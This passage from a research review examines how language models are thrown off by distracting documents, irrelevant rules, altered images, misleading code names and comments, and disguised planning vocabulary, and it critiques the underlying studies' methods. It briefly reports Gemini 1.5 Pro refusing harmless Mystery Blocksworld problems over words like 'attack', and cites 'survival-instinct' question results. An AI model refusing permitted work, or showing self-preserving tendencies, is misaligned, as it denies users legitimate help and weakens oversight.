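The average is a harmonic mean, 11 divided by the sum of the reciprocals of the eleven scores, so a single very low score pulls it down sharply. By the ordinary mean, Gemini fell from 80.2 to 57.0 with hard negatives, a relative drop of 29% instead of 38%. The difference is larger for the paper's headline figure, a drop of "up to 80%", which is for the small model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Its harmonic mean fell from 32.4 to 6.3, and its score on the shop tasks fell from 10.2 to 0.8. Its ordinary mean fell from 48.5 to 26.8, a relative drop of 45%.

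Gemini lost 51 points on MultihopRAG and fewer than 5 on AIME25. Its small loss on AIME25 does not show that distractors are harmless in mathematics, because the distractors there were shorter and DeepSeek-R1 fell from 76.0 to 41.4 on the same problems. Losses on MultihopRAG also varied by model, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b fell only from 77.0 to 72.4. One Qwen model's hard-negative score on MultihopRAG is 28.0 in the paper's main results and 61.0 in its training experiment, apparently for the same untrained model, so single scores may be unreliable. The overall pattern is more reliable, since all seven models did worse in all three altered conditions, and each had its lowest average with hard negatives.

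Lee and colleagues also argue that random text is enough to make a model misaligned, citing Gemini's fall from 94.0 to 60.5 on BBQ. In their results, that fall occurred with hard negatives, and random documents lowered the score only to 90.0. The survival-instinct questions fit their claim better, because random chat did far more damage than hard negatives on those questions.

### Irrelevant text or contrary evidence

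A hard negative should not help answer the question, and some of the published examples meet that standard. In one BBQ item, a bartender and a psychologist are talking to store security, and the question is which of them was not involved in theft. The distractor is about a listening device that vanished from a display case.

Other examples contain evidence for a wrong answer. One question asks who has won the Grammy award for album of the year most often. The added text opens with fan comments claiming that Taylor Swift holds the record with four wins, but a later passage credits an engineer, Serban Ghenea, with five. Under the definitions used here, the fan comments are a red herring. In another BBQ item, two parents refuse to sign a permission slip, and the question is who strictly obeys their husband. The correct answer is "not enough information". With the distractor, the model chose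 the mother, citing in its working a story in which she listens to her husband at home and accepts his view. A reader who took that story as part of the case might also choose the mother.

The wording of the task may have encouraged this. In the clean version of the same item, the model's working refers to an instruction that each document "advocates for one specific option". If the version with the distractor included the same instruction, the model had been told to treat the distractor as evidence.

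Lee and colleagues filtered the generated passages by using a language model to check that each one neither changed nor revealed the answer. But the filtering prompts call the distractor an "incorrect option" and require it to be the same type of thing as the correct answer, so if the answer is a date, the distractor must be a date too. These criteria are designed for wrong options in a multiple-choice test and are poorly suited to long passages. The filter removed only 2.7% of the items, while the strict audit in the 2026 retest of the kiwi problems rejected or marked as doubtful almost nine tenths of the model-written statements.

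Part of the hard-negative drop therefore measures how models handle conflicting evidence. This matters for systems that read search results, but it is a different problem from ignoring irrelevant text. The objection applies less to the random documents and chats, which still lowered Gemini's average by 7 and 15 points, respectively.

### Agents that use tools

The shop and airline tasks test agents, which are models that take several steps and call tools such as a booking system. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the shop tasks fell from 74.8 to 70.4 with random documents, 40.0 with random chat and 25.2 with hard negatives. Five of the other six models scored between 48 and 68 on the clean shop tasks and between 20 and 27 with hard negatives. Scores usually fell less on the airline tasks, where Gemini's went from 52.0 to 44.0.

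These drops are hard to compare with those on other datasets because TauBench scores strictly, rewarding success on every one of several attempts, whereas most of NoisyBench counts an item as solved if any attempt succeeds. It is also unclear which model was distracted, since TauBench uses a second language model to play the customer, following a written brief. The one published distractor for these tasks imitates such a brief, with remarks about loyalty emails, a free-baggage offer and a credit card that may or may not qualify for it. If the simulated customer received this text, it may have behaved differently and caused some of the failures.

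Lee and colleagues also gave reasoning models a document search and a calculator for the other tasks. The tools raised scores on clean items, but when any of the three distractors was present, the models did worse with tools than without them. The researchers suggest that an agent accepts what its tools return and carries early mistakes into later steps. It may also base new searches on contaminated text and collect more irrelevant material.

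An agent can also face distractors in its list of tools. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) describes a set of 100 invented tools that includes near-duplicates, such as `search_emails` and `search_email_ids`, and premature tools, such as one that updates a calendar event before the agent knows which event it is. *ToolMenuBench* (2026) reports results for a method that filters the list before the agent chooses. Success was lowest with premature tools, at 84.4%, and highest with near-duplicates, at 90.6%, though the filter may have removed many of the near-duplicates. Even with the filter, the agent made about 0.4 wrong calls per task.

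### Rewarding a model for finding the useful text

Lee and colleagues tried several remedies. Special prompts made little consistent difference, and training models to imitate written solutions usually lowered their scores. Reinforcement learning worked better. In this method, a model produces its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

Their main proposal adds a second reward to the usual one for a correct answer. They added it because a model rewarded only for correct answers gets the same reward whether it used the right source, guessed or remembered the answer. The training questions came with various mixtures of distractors and useful hints. To earn the extra reward, the model had to copy or paraphrase the useful information between two markers while working out its answer, and another language model judged whether it had chosen the right text. The table gives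 average scores with hard negatives.

| Model | Untrained | Reward for answers | Both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.3 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41.6 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

The second reward added about 2 points for each model, so most of the two smaller models' improvement came from the ordinary reward. Training also raised scores on clean items, so some of the gain is general improvement rather than resistance to distractors. The most striking result, a rise from 35.7 to 55.5 for Qwen3-4B with random documents, seems to be a miscalculation, because the harmonic mean of the eleven scores behind it is 44.6.

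*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a model developer's report, describes the simpler remedy of training the model on questions paired with irrelevant documents. Before this training, adding documents that did not contain the answer cut the model's accuracy on factual questions by 30–40% in relative terms. Afterwards, the relative drop was 10%.

### Irrelevant rules in logic problems

Logic problems avoid the doubt about contrary evidence, because a computer can verify that an added rule leaves the answer unchanged. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) uses the simplest version. The model receives four rules that form a chain (if X0 then X1, if X1 then X2, and so on), the fact that X0 holds, and the question whether X4 is true. Each X is a random string of characters. The chain's rules are separated by 1 to 128 others, such as "if Y0 then Y1", that share no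 terms with the chain.

Sixteen open-weight models were tested on 20 problems at each level. Accuracy was stable for most of them with 32 irrelevant rules, although Llama 3.1 8B fell to 90%. Nine models never scored below 95%, and several, including Qwen3.5-9B, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 27B, made no errors with 128 rules. The lowest score was 65%, from a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 with 64 rules.

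This is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because a model with a true accuracy of about 84% could plausibly get 20 out of 20. More seriously, the correct answer to every problem in this part of the study is "True", so a model that always answered "True" would score 100%. In another part, where the rules contradicted one another and the expected answer was "Indeterminate", the ordinary models still almost always answered "True". Their perfect scores with distractors may partly reflect this tendency. This concern applies less to reasoning models such as gpt-oss-20b, which answered "Indeterminate" in most of the contradictory cases.

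*QMFOL* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made the irrelevant rules resemble the relevant ones. Each problem contains rules, facts and a conclusion, and the model has to say whether the conclusion is true, false or unknown. The three answers are equally common. The problems require 5 to 20 linked rules, with up to 20 additional conditions spread among them.

A program creates each distractor either by copying a real rule and replacing one property with a new one, or by writing a new rule that connects a property from the problem to between one and four new properties. As an invented example of the first method, if the real rule is that a student who has passed the comprehensive exam and is enrolled in the capstone course is eligible to graduate, the copy might be about a student who has passed the exam and plays in the orchestra. A language model then translates everything into English and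 back into logic, and a theorem prover, a program that checks logical deductions, confirms that the intended answer still follows.

The table gives accuracy in percent on 576 problems at each level, with drops calculated before rounding.

| Model | No distractors | 10 | 20 | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7 | 98.6 | 98.8 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 98.1 | 97.4 | 96.4 | 1.7 |
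| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 92.4 | 91.0 | 89.8 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.2 | 92.2 | 87.8 | 9.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.9 | 79.0 | 76.6 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 68.1 | 60.9 | 54.7 | 13.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no reasoning | 87.7 | 73.1 | 66.1 | 21.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.7 | 62.0 | 50.3 | 26.4 |

The scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, two of the leading models of early 2026, fell only slightly. Gemini's loss amounts to five problems out of 576. Both models scored close to the maximum, however. DeepSeek-V3.2 lost far less when it reasoned at length than when it did not, although its clean scores in the two modes were fairly close. Qwen3-32B also reasoned at length, yet it had the largest drop.

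### Similarity, number and length

Twenty distractor rules also make a problem about 600 tokens longer, and the extra length might explain the drop. To check this, Zheng and colleagues added 600 tokens of filler, labelled as unimportant, to the problems without distractors. Qwen3-32B scored 76.7% with no added text, 75.7% with the filler and 50.3% with the 20 rules, so length alone explains about 1 point of the 26-point drop. This control covers only one model, and filler labelled as unimportant is easy to ignore.

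A much longer range appears in *The First Drop of Ink* (2026), which tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small model of 2024, on factual questions with between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens of text. When all the distractors were easy ones, accuracy was 89.0% at the shortest length and 87.0% at the longest. Replacing some of them with hard distractors, while keeping the total at 128,000 tokens, had a much larger effect:

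| Share of hard distractors | 0% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at 128,000 tokens | 87.0 | 85.5 | 76.0 | 72.5 | 62.5 |

Accuracy fell by 14.5 points when misleading passages made up 10% of the text, and by only 10 more when their share rose to 80%. This suggests that removing half of the misleading passages from a search system's results may help very little. At 4,000 tokens, even a share of 80% lowered accuracy by only 5 points. But a longer text with the same share contains more misleading passages, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of their number.

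Two other studies also found that distractors do more harm when they resemble the question. In *UNREAL* (2026), the passage with the answer was always present, but passages that a search had selected as similar to the question lowered performance more than the same number of random passages. The gap widened as the number of passages grew. In NoisyBench, accuracy fell as the measured similarity between distractor and question rose. Lee and colleagues found that a mixture of several kinds of distractor lowered scores more than any single kind of the same total length.

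The number of distractors matters mainly when they compete with the relevant material. Qwen3.5-9B made no errors with 128 rules about unrelated terms, while the larger Qwen3.5-27B lost 9 points with 20 rules that shared terms with the problem. The second test was also harder in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. Unrelated text can still do harm, as the random chats in NoisyBench show, but *MUDDLE* (2026) cites earlier work in which some off-topic documents improved the answers.

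### Distractors in images

*Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models that accept images on Distract-Bench, a set of 506 altered pictures with questions. The pictures include charts, tables, geometry problems and everyday scenes. Experts first altered 100 images by hand, adding something clear, true and irrelevant to the question. An invented example is a correct note about exports added to a chart when the question is about imports. GPT-5.5 then used these images as examples to write editing instructions for other pictures, and an image generator carried out the instructions. Human reviewers checked every result and rejected those that changed the answer. The rules allowed an addition to suggest a plausible wrong answer, so some distractors are red herrings.

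The experiment compared ordinary models with reasoning models built from them. The last two columns show how often a model's output mentioned the distractor when its answer was right and when it was wrong. All figures are percentages except the drop, which is in percentage points.

| Model | Clean | Altered | Drop | Mentions, right answers | Mentions, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.0 | 73.7 | 6.3 | 13.7 | 33.8 |
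| Five reasoning versions of it | 71.9–83.4 | 61.3–75.3 | 8.1–12.8 | 12.0–27.3 | 32.6–44.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.8 | 83.6 | 1.2 | 35.0 | 50.6 |
| Its reasoning version | 85.0 | 81.0 | 4.0 | 32.2 | 67.7 |
| GPT-4o | 76.7 | 69.2 | 7.5 | 13.5 | 43.8 |
| GPT-5 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 3.6 | 9.1 | 53.4 |

All six reasoning versions lost more accuracy than the models they came from, whereas reasoning reduced the drop for DeepSeek in the logic test. When Sun and colleagues degraded the original versions of the same 506 images with effects such as blur and noise, the reasoning versions kept, on average, a slightly larger share of their accuracy on the clean images than the ordinary models did. Their larger losses are therefore not simply due to being worse at handling altered pictures. The image models are much smaller than DeepSeek, and five of the six reasoning versions share one parent, so neither result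 establishes whether reasoning helps in general.

Every model mentioned the distractor more often in wrong answers than in right ones. Sun and colleagues conclude that distractors enter the reasoning and cause errors. That probably happens in some cases, but mentioning a distractor does not prove that it caused the error. GPT-5 gave a wrong answer and mentioned the distractor on 11.3% of the items, but its accuracy fell by only 3.6 points. Unless many other answers changed from wrong to right, GPT-5 would have gotten most of those items wrong without the distractor too.

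## Misleading names and comments in program code

Testers can mislead a model about program code without adding anything to it, by giving parts such as variables and functions the wrong names. They can check this kind of change more reliably than an added sentence or passage, because a computer can run both versions of the program and compare the results.

### One function, three sets of names

This Python function returns the largest number in a list:

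```python
def find_maximum(numbers):
    best = numbers[0]
    for number in numbers:
        if number > best:
            best = number
    return best
```

It stores the first number as `best`, goes through the list and updates `best` whenever it reaches a larger number. Given the list 3, 9, 4, it returns 9. With neutral names, the function looks like this:

```python
def func0(para0):
    var0 = para0[0]
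    for var1 in para0:
        if var1 > var0:
            var0 = var1
    return var0
```

A tester can take misleading names from another program. Suppose that a function called `count_vowels` goes through a `text` one `letter` at a time and keeps a `total` of the vowels. Its four names fit into the first function:

```python
def count_vowels(text):
    total = text[0]
    for letter in text:
        if letter > total:
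            total = letter
    return total
```

Given 3, 9, 4, this version also returns 9, although nothing in it counts vowels. Python uses a name only to connect the place where a program stores a value with the places where it uses that value, so the name's English meaning has no effect. The tester must replace every occurrence of a name and give different variables different names. If `best` and `number` both became `item`, the function would return the last number in the list instead of the largest.

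Even careful renaming can break a program if code in another file refers to a parameter by its old name, as in `find_maximum(numbers=[3, 9, 4])`. It can also break a program that builds a name as text while running and then looks up whatever has that name. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* that no procedure can detect every such lookup in advance, although they are rare for Python's built-in functions.

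### Swapped built-in functions

An early and severe test of how models handle names used Python's built-in functions `len` and `print`. Normally, `len` gives the length of a list or text, and `print` displays something on the screen. The line `len, print = print, len` exchanges the two names. After this line, a program must use `len(print(x))` instead of the usual `print(len(x))` to display the length of `x`.

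Miceli-Barone and colleagues took 1,000 functions from public code and added a line before each one that swapped the names of two built-in functions. The swap made the function's original body wrong, so they compared the probability each model gave that body with the probability it gave a corrected one. Every model preferred the wrong body every time, and in some families, including GPT-3, larger models preferred it more strongly. When chat models were asked to choose between the two versions, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were right less than 4% of the time, and two early Claude models were right between 10% and 18% of the time. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time, so the chat models were systematically following the usual meanings of the names.

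Swapping names is a harsher test than ordinary renaming because it reverses the meaning of some of the most common words in Python. The correct answer resembles almost nothing in a model's training data, so its low probability partly reflects how unusual the code is. The results also come from models that are now several generations old.

### Face/Off

Shen and colleagues designed a more controlled test called Face/Off. Besides the original, neutral and misleading names, it uses a fourth set of "similar" names, which are close in meaning to the originals. CodeBERT, an older code model, helps to select them.

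The misleading names come from a randomly chosen program, called the donor. If the dataset has categories, the donor comes from a different category than the program being renamed. Its names replace that program's names by type and order of appearance, as in the `count_vowels` example, so function name replaces function name, first parameter replaces first parameter, and so on. Nobody checks that the borrowed names are wrong for the renamed program, so a few may fit by accident.

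Only names defined inside the program change, not those of outside functions. An automated check then compares the syntax trees of the two versions, which represent the structure of the code. If a description of the program contains the function's name, it changes there too, but this affected only 2 of the 600 descriptions in the main dataset.

For code completion, the models received the header and first lines of a HumanEval function, without the description of what it should do, and had to write the rest. The table gives the percentage of functions that passed the benchmark's tests.

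| Model | Original | Similar | Neutral | Misleading | Relative drop, original to misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 66.9 | 61.4 | 65.4 | 55.5 | 17% |
| Llama 3 70B | 62.2 | 52.3 | 58.3 | 40.9 | 34% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 86.2 | 83.1 | 89.4 | 57.5 | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.2 | 76.4 | 83.9 | 73.2 | 17% |

Misleading names caused nearly all of the drop in scores. Neutral names lowered three models' scores by 2 to 4 points and raised DeepSeek-Coder-V2's by 3. Replacing neutral names with misleading ones lowered scores by 10 to 32 points. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 127 problems, where 4 points is about five problems, so the small effects of neutral names may be due to chance.

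All four models did worse with similar names than with neutral ones. Shen and colleagues suggest that a near-synonym can add its own associations, but they did not test this explanation.

One function in the set calculates the mean absolute deviation, the average distance of the numbers in a list from their mean. GPT-3.5 completed it correctly with the original names and with neutral names. In the misleading version, the function was called `even_odd_count`, and its first line calculated the mean but stored it as `even_count`. GPT-3.5 then wrote code that counted the even and odd numbers and returned the difference between the two counts.

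This error is partly reasonable. Without a description, a function's name is the most direct evidence of what its author wanted. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) reports that people also confidently misread code with misleading names. Still, the models completed 58% to 89% of the functions when the names were neutral, so the opening lines were usually enough to identify the task. Some models may also have remembered the solutions, since HumanEval is an old and widely copied benchmark.

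### Errors that follow the names

A drop in accuracy could mean only that strange names confuse models. To test whether the meaning of the names misleads models, Shen and colleagues gave each model a program and two descriptions, one of that program and one of the donor program, and asked which description fitted the program. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

| Model | Original | Neutral | Misleading |
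|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.84 | 81.35 | 52.39 |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.63 | 98.63 | 73.27 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 98.98 | 98.63 | 78.66 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.98 | 98.98 | 76.11 |

Removing the helpful names made almost no difference for the three stronger models, so they could identify the right description from the code alone. When the programs had the donor's names, GPT-4o-mini chose the donor's description for almost a quarter of them. Such errors are better evidence than the completion scores that the names themselves misled the models, because the correct description was one of the options.

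The models did worse when they had to judge whether a single description matched a program than when they chose between two. GPT-4o-mini accepted 76.5% of the true descriptions when the program had its original names, 59.5% when the names were neutral and 39.2% when they were misleading. Yet it almost never chose wrongly between two descriptions of a program with neutral names. It could apparently tell which description was better but was reluctant to accept a true one without support from the names.

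Results on a third task, writing a one-sentence summary, are harder to interpret. The score measures how much wording a summary shares with a human description. Removing the original names lowered GPT-4o-mini's score from 17.8 to 14.4, and misleading names lowered it only slightly further, to 13.7. Human descriptions often use the same words as good names, so a summary can lose points without being wrong. The score also depends little on the program's logic. When GPT-3.5 received programs with all their words and symbols in random order, its score fell from 18.8 to 15.0, the same score it got with neutral names.

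Summaries of code with misleading names resembled the description of the program that the names came from more than an unrelated description, though they were still closer to the true description. In another comparison, changing a single function name lowered the score more than changing a parameter or variable name, even though function names occur least often. This may be because a function name usually describes the whole program, but the experiment did not separate this from other differences between kinds of name.

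### When a few lines settle the answer

In a control experiment, Shen and colleagues asked for the type of a variable, which the code itself determines. A type is a kind of value, such as a whole number, a piece of text or a list. If a program contains `age = []`, then `age` is a list, whatever its name suggests. They selected 317 variables whose types followed from nearby code, removed comments that revealed the type, and renamed only the variable in question. They took the misleading names from variables of a different type.

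| Name of the variable | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.5 | 82.6 | 90.2 |
| Neutral | 88.3 | 79.5 | 90.2 |
| Misleading | 89.0 | 84.9 | 87.4 |

Replacing the original names did not change scores by a statistically significant amount after correction for multiple tests. The one significant difference was that GPT-4o-mini scored 5.4 points higher with misleading names than with neutral ones, which is the opposite direction from the main results.

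The control limits how far the other results generalise, because it shows that models do not follow a misleading name in every task. They may well ignore one when a line or two of code is enough to answer the question. But the control changed one name per program, while the other experiments changed as many as possible. The remaining helpful names may have kept the models from being misled, and many of the questions were easy, so the control cannot show which of these differences made the effect disappear.

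### Attempted remedies

Shen and colleagues tried two changes to the prompt for the summary task. One added solved examples with altered names. The other told the model that the names might be unreliable and had it replace them with neutral ones before answering. Both changes recovered part of the loss from misleading names for several models, but not all of it, even when combined.

They also retrained smaller models on code with neutral names. Before retraining, CodeT5, an older model built for code, scored 22.6 on programs with original names and 11.7 on programs with misleading ones. Afterward, it scored 20.9 and 15.0, so the gap narrowed partly because the model made less use of good names. Training on an equal mix of original and neutral names left the first score almost unchanged at 22.7 but raised the second only to 12.3.

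Face/Off appeared in September 2026, but the large language models it tested date from 2023 and 2024, and none is a reasoning model. Its results are good evidence of how names can mislead a model, but they don't reliably indicate how often this happens with current models.

### Misleading comments in CodeCrash

*CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gave models a complete program with an input and asked for its output, which anyone can check by running the program. The doubt about missing descriptions does not arise here, because the model sees the whole program. The test had 800 questions about short synthetic programs and 479 about programs that people had written. Seventeen models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered without writing out any reasoning.

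The experiment used seven kinds of change:

- Neutral names replaced the original ones.
- Conditions became longer but stayed equivalent, as when `x > 3` becomes `not (x <= 3)`.
- Dead code included branches that never run, functions that nothing calls and variables with the same names as real ones.
- A combined version used all three of these changes.
- Misleading comments, notes that the computer ignores, made false statements about loops, conditions and other parts of the program.
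- Misleading print statements displayed similar messages on the screen.
- A misleading hint was a comment with a plausible but wrong claim about the program's result.

The table gives the average drop in percentage points.

| Change | Synthetic programs | Human-written programs | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral names | 2.4 | 8.2 | 4.6 |
| Longer conditions | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Dead code | 8.0 | 3.9 | 6.5 |
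| All three combined | 13.2 | 15.5 | 14.0 |
| Misleading comments | 12.0 | 16.0 | 13.5 |
| Misleading print statements | 12.3 | 15.0 | 13.3 |
| Misleading hint | 7.1 | 17.8 | 11.1 |

Neutral names had little effect on the synthetic programs because their functions were already called `f`. On the human-written programs, they lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 16.8 points and Llama 3.1 70B's by only 1.4. Dead code lowered scores more on the synthetic programs than on the human-written ones. Lam and colleagues attribute this to the informative names in the human-written programs, which may have helped the models find the relevant code. The combined version removed those names, and scores fell more on the human-written programs.

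CodeCrash shows that false comments and hints in a program can also lower accuracy, even when the code fully determines the answer. It has no misleading identifiers, so it does not repeat the main comparison in Face/Off.

For the same seventeen models, step-by-step answers reduced the average relative drop from 24.1% to 14.9% with misleading comments and from 19.7% to 6.2% with a misleading hint. The reduction was smaller with misleading print statements, from 23.6% to 19.6%. The program executes print statements, and the models often included their messages in the working.

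An instruction to ignore comments had almost no effect on direct answers. GPT-4o scored 64.5% on the clean human-written programs, 45.7% with misleading comments, and 45.9% when the prompt also included the instruction. The instruction helped more when the model worked step by step. It raised DeepSeek-V3's score with misleading comments from 70.2% to 82.1%, compared with 92.1% on clean programs.

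Misleading comments did no harm when the task was reversed and the model had to find an input that produces a given output. With direct answers, the average score of the seventeen models rose by a relative 4%. Many inputs can be correct in this task, and a false comment sometimes led a model to a simple input that happened to work. Given a false comment that a loop never runs, for instance, a model might propose an empty list, which could be a valid answer. A higher score after a change therefore does not prove that the model understood the program.

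### Reasoning models and false hints

Lam and colleagues also tested three reasoning models from 2025. The next table gives their results on the human-written programs, with drops in percentage points. The last column shows how a misleading hint changed the average number of reasoning tokens.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Drop, three changes combined | Drop, comments | Drop, hint | Tokens, clean → hint |
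|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low effort | 99.0 | 0.6 | 12.3 | 19.6 | 240 → 330 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 100.0 | 0.2 | 5.6 | 28.4 | 1,084 → 3,767 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.8 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 0.6 | 906 → 2,597 |
| QwQ-32B | 99.0 | 0.2 | 4.6 | 1.0 | 1,518 → 3,713 |

Neutral names, longer conditions and dead code together barely affected any of the reasoning models, while ordinary models answering directly lost 15.5 points on the same programs. When given a false hint, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B almost always rejected it, but they used far more reasoning to do so. OpenAI's o3-mini often gave a wrong answer, and did so more often at higher reasoning effort, so longer reasoning does not by itself protect a model from a false hint.

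QwQ-32B's average accuracy drop of 1 point doesn't reflect its rare, extreme failures, which use a lot of computation. On 4 of the 479 questions, the model produced more than 32,000 tokens. In the case that Lam and colleagues examined closely, it first worked out the right output, then turned to the conflicting hint and repeated the calculation again and again. It ended by writing "Hmm" more than 12,000 times.

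### Tests of 2026 models

Current models can still repeat a wrong name from code in their answers, even when they seem to understand the code. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 two scrambled JavaScript programs that contained wrong names and asked it to make them readable. One program simulated objects that push each other apart, but the force was named `attraction`. Claude kept wrong names in the code in every run with the basic request. In 15 of 17 runs on this program, it also described the actual operation correctly in a comment or explanation in the same answer.

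The form of the request affected whether Claude kept the wrong names. Three versions of the prompt included an instruction to check the names, in one case against the mathematics, but Claude kept the wrong names in all nine runs. When asked for a fresh implementation, Claude kept `attraction` in one run out of five and kept none of the wrong names in the second program. Claude had also corrected wrong names when given readable code, though each of those tests was a single run.

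Guzmán Lorenzo acknowledges that a model asked to restore a scrambled program should perhaps keep the names it finds there. If so, Claude followed the request and did not misunderstand anything. The study is also small, and the one person who designed and ran it also judged the comments, knowing which names were wrong.

Names had a larger effect on a harder task. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model of 2026, on finding known bugs in real software. The agent succeeded in 63.3% of runs on the original code, 58.3% with comments removed, 53.3% with dead code inserted, and 23.3% with confusing identifier names. These percentages fit 20 tasks with three runs each, so the confusing names reduced the number of successful runs by 24, which chance could hardly explain. Chance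 could explain the reductions of three runs after removing comments and six after inserting dead code.

Zhu and colleagues did not include neutral names in this comparison, so the 40-point drop combines the loss of true hints with the effect of false ones. When the agent was told what had been changed and allowed to rewrite the code before searching, it could give things meaningful names again, and the experimenters' renaming lost much of its effect. Like Claude, the agent could work out better names but did not normally do so during the task.

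*NameTrap* (2026) tested six coding agents running a Qwen 3.5 model. Misleading names led to insecure code in 31.1% of cases, compared with 11.8% for random names and 6.6% for neutral names.

Milder changes have had much smaller effects on agents. In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents 54 reported problems to fix in real software projects. The problems came from two benchmarks, and two agent programs each ran with four models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5, for 16 combinations of program, model and benchmark. For every problem, each agent made 20 attempts on the original project and one on each of 20 altered versions. Each altered version combined three of 14 kinds of change, such as replacing variable names with synonyms, rewriting loops or adding dead code.

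The success rate fell in 13 of the 16 combinations, but the drop was distinguishable from chance in only six. The largest drop, 6.7 points, was for Claude Opus 4.5 with one of the agent programs, and three problems accounted for about two thirds of it. The same model lost only 1.8 points with that agent program on the other benchmark, so a single figure for a model's robustness would be misleading. Even among problems that the agents solved, the altered versions raised the cost by up to 22.9%, an effect that success rates don't measure.

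Some of the dead code contained words from the problem report, so that it would appear when an agent searched for those words. In one case, this sent Claude Opus 4.5 to irrelevant parts of the project. In another, an agent running MiniMax M2.5 found the changes in the project's history and reversed them all before making its final edits.

The small drops are consistent with the 40-point fall in the bug-finding test. Mahmud and colleagues altered about 7% of the lines in a typical project, and their new variable names were synonyms, which keep most of the original names' meaning. The agents in their test also had a written report of the problem, whereas the bug-finding agent had only the code.

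## Planning and language problems with disguised words

Testers can also rename things in a problem stated in words if the problem states every rule the solver needs, as planning problems do. In a planning problem, the solver receives a starting situation, a list of permitted actions and a goal, and has to find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. The rules define what each action does, so renaming an action doesn't change which plans work, and a program can check a plan step by step.

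### Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld

In Blocksworld, a standard planning exercise, one hand moves blocks between a table and stacks. Suppose that blocks A and B are on the table with nothing on top of them, the hand is empty, and the goal is to have A on B. The plan has two steps:

1. Pick up A. This requires A to be on the table with nothing on it and the hand to be empty. Afterwards, the hand holds A.
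2. Stack A on B. This requires the hand to hold A and B to have nothing on it. Afterwards, A is on B and the hand is empty.

Mystery Blocksworld keeps these rules but replaces the words:

| Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|
| nothing is on A | province a |
| A is on the table | planet a |
| the hand is empty | harmony |
| the hand holds A | pain a |
| A is on B | a craves b |
| pick up A | attack a |
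| stack A on B | overcome a from b |

The goal is now that a craves b, and the plan is as follows:

1. Attack a. This requires province a, planet a and harmony. All three stop being true, and pain a becomes true.
2. Overcome a from b. This requires pain a and province b. Both stop being true, while harmony, province a and "a craves b" become true.

The new words remove a helpful cue, since "stack" suggests what the action does, unlike "overcome". They may also mislead the model, because "attack" and "craves" have meanings that do not fit the problem. A second disguise replaces words with random strings, such as `u64y1a9apusmslxb` for "pick up". These work like neutral names in code, although a 16-character string is harder to copy correctly than `var1`.

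### Results from 2023 and 2024

*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on 600 problems with three to five blocks. When OpenAI released the reasoning model o1-preview, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) compared it with the ordinary models of the time on the same problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

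| Model | Original words | Unrelated words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, with one solved example | 34.3 | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, no example | 62.6 | 0.8 | – |
| o1-preview, no example | 97.8 | 52.8 | 37.3 |

Removing the helpful words was enough to cause the whole drop in scores. GPT-4 did slightly better with unrelated words than with random strings, but its score with random strings was so close to zero that false meanings could hardly have lowered it further. o1-preview scored high enough with random strings for a drop to be visible, and it also did better with the unrelated words. However, the o1-preview comparison is confounded because the 2024 paper describes a different prompt format for the random strings, and Mystery Blocksworld had been public long enough to appear in the model's training data.

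Face/Off found the reverse pattern, in which neutral names in code did little harm and misleading ones did a lot. A likely reason is that renaming leaves a program's loops and arithmetic in their usual form, while Mystery Blocksworld replaces nearly every informative word. The misleading names in Face/Off also came from a real program and suggested a specific wrong task, whereas "attack" and "feast" in Mystery Blocksworld do not suggest any particular wrong plan.

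In one case, the added meanings did cause a failure unrelated to planning. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer the Mystery problems, and Google's safety filter rated the exchange as possibly dangerous, presumably because of words such as "attack" and "pain".

GPT-4 solved only 10% of the disguised problems even when Valmeekam and colleagues put a full translation of the words in the prompt. If vocabulary were the only obstacle, the translation should have removed most of the drop in its score. Valmeekam and colleagues took this as evidence that ordinary language models retrieve approximate solutions rather than reason them out. But the translation also adds work, since the model has to translate the problem, plan and translate back, and GPT-4 solved only about a third of the problems even in their original words.

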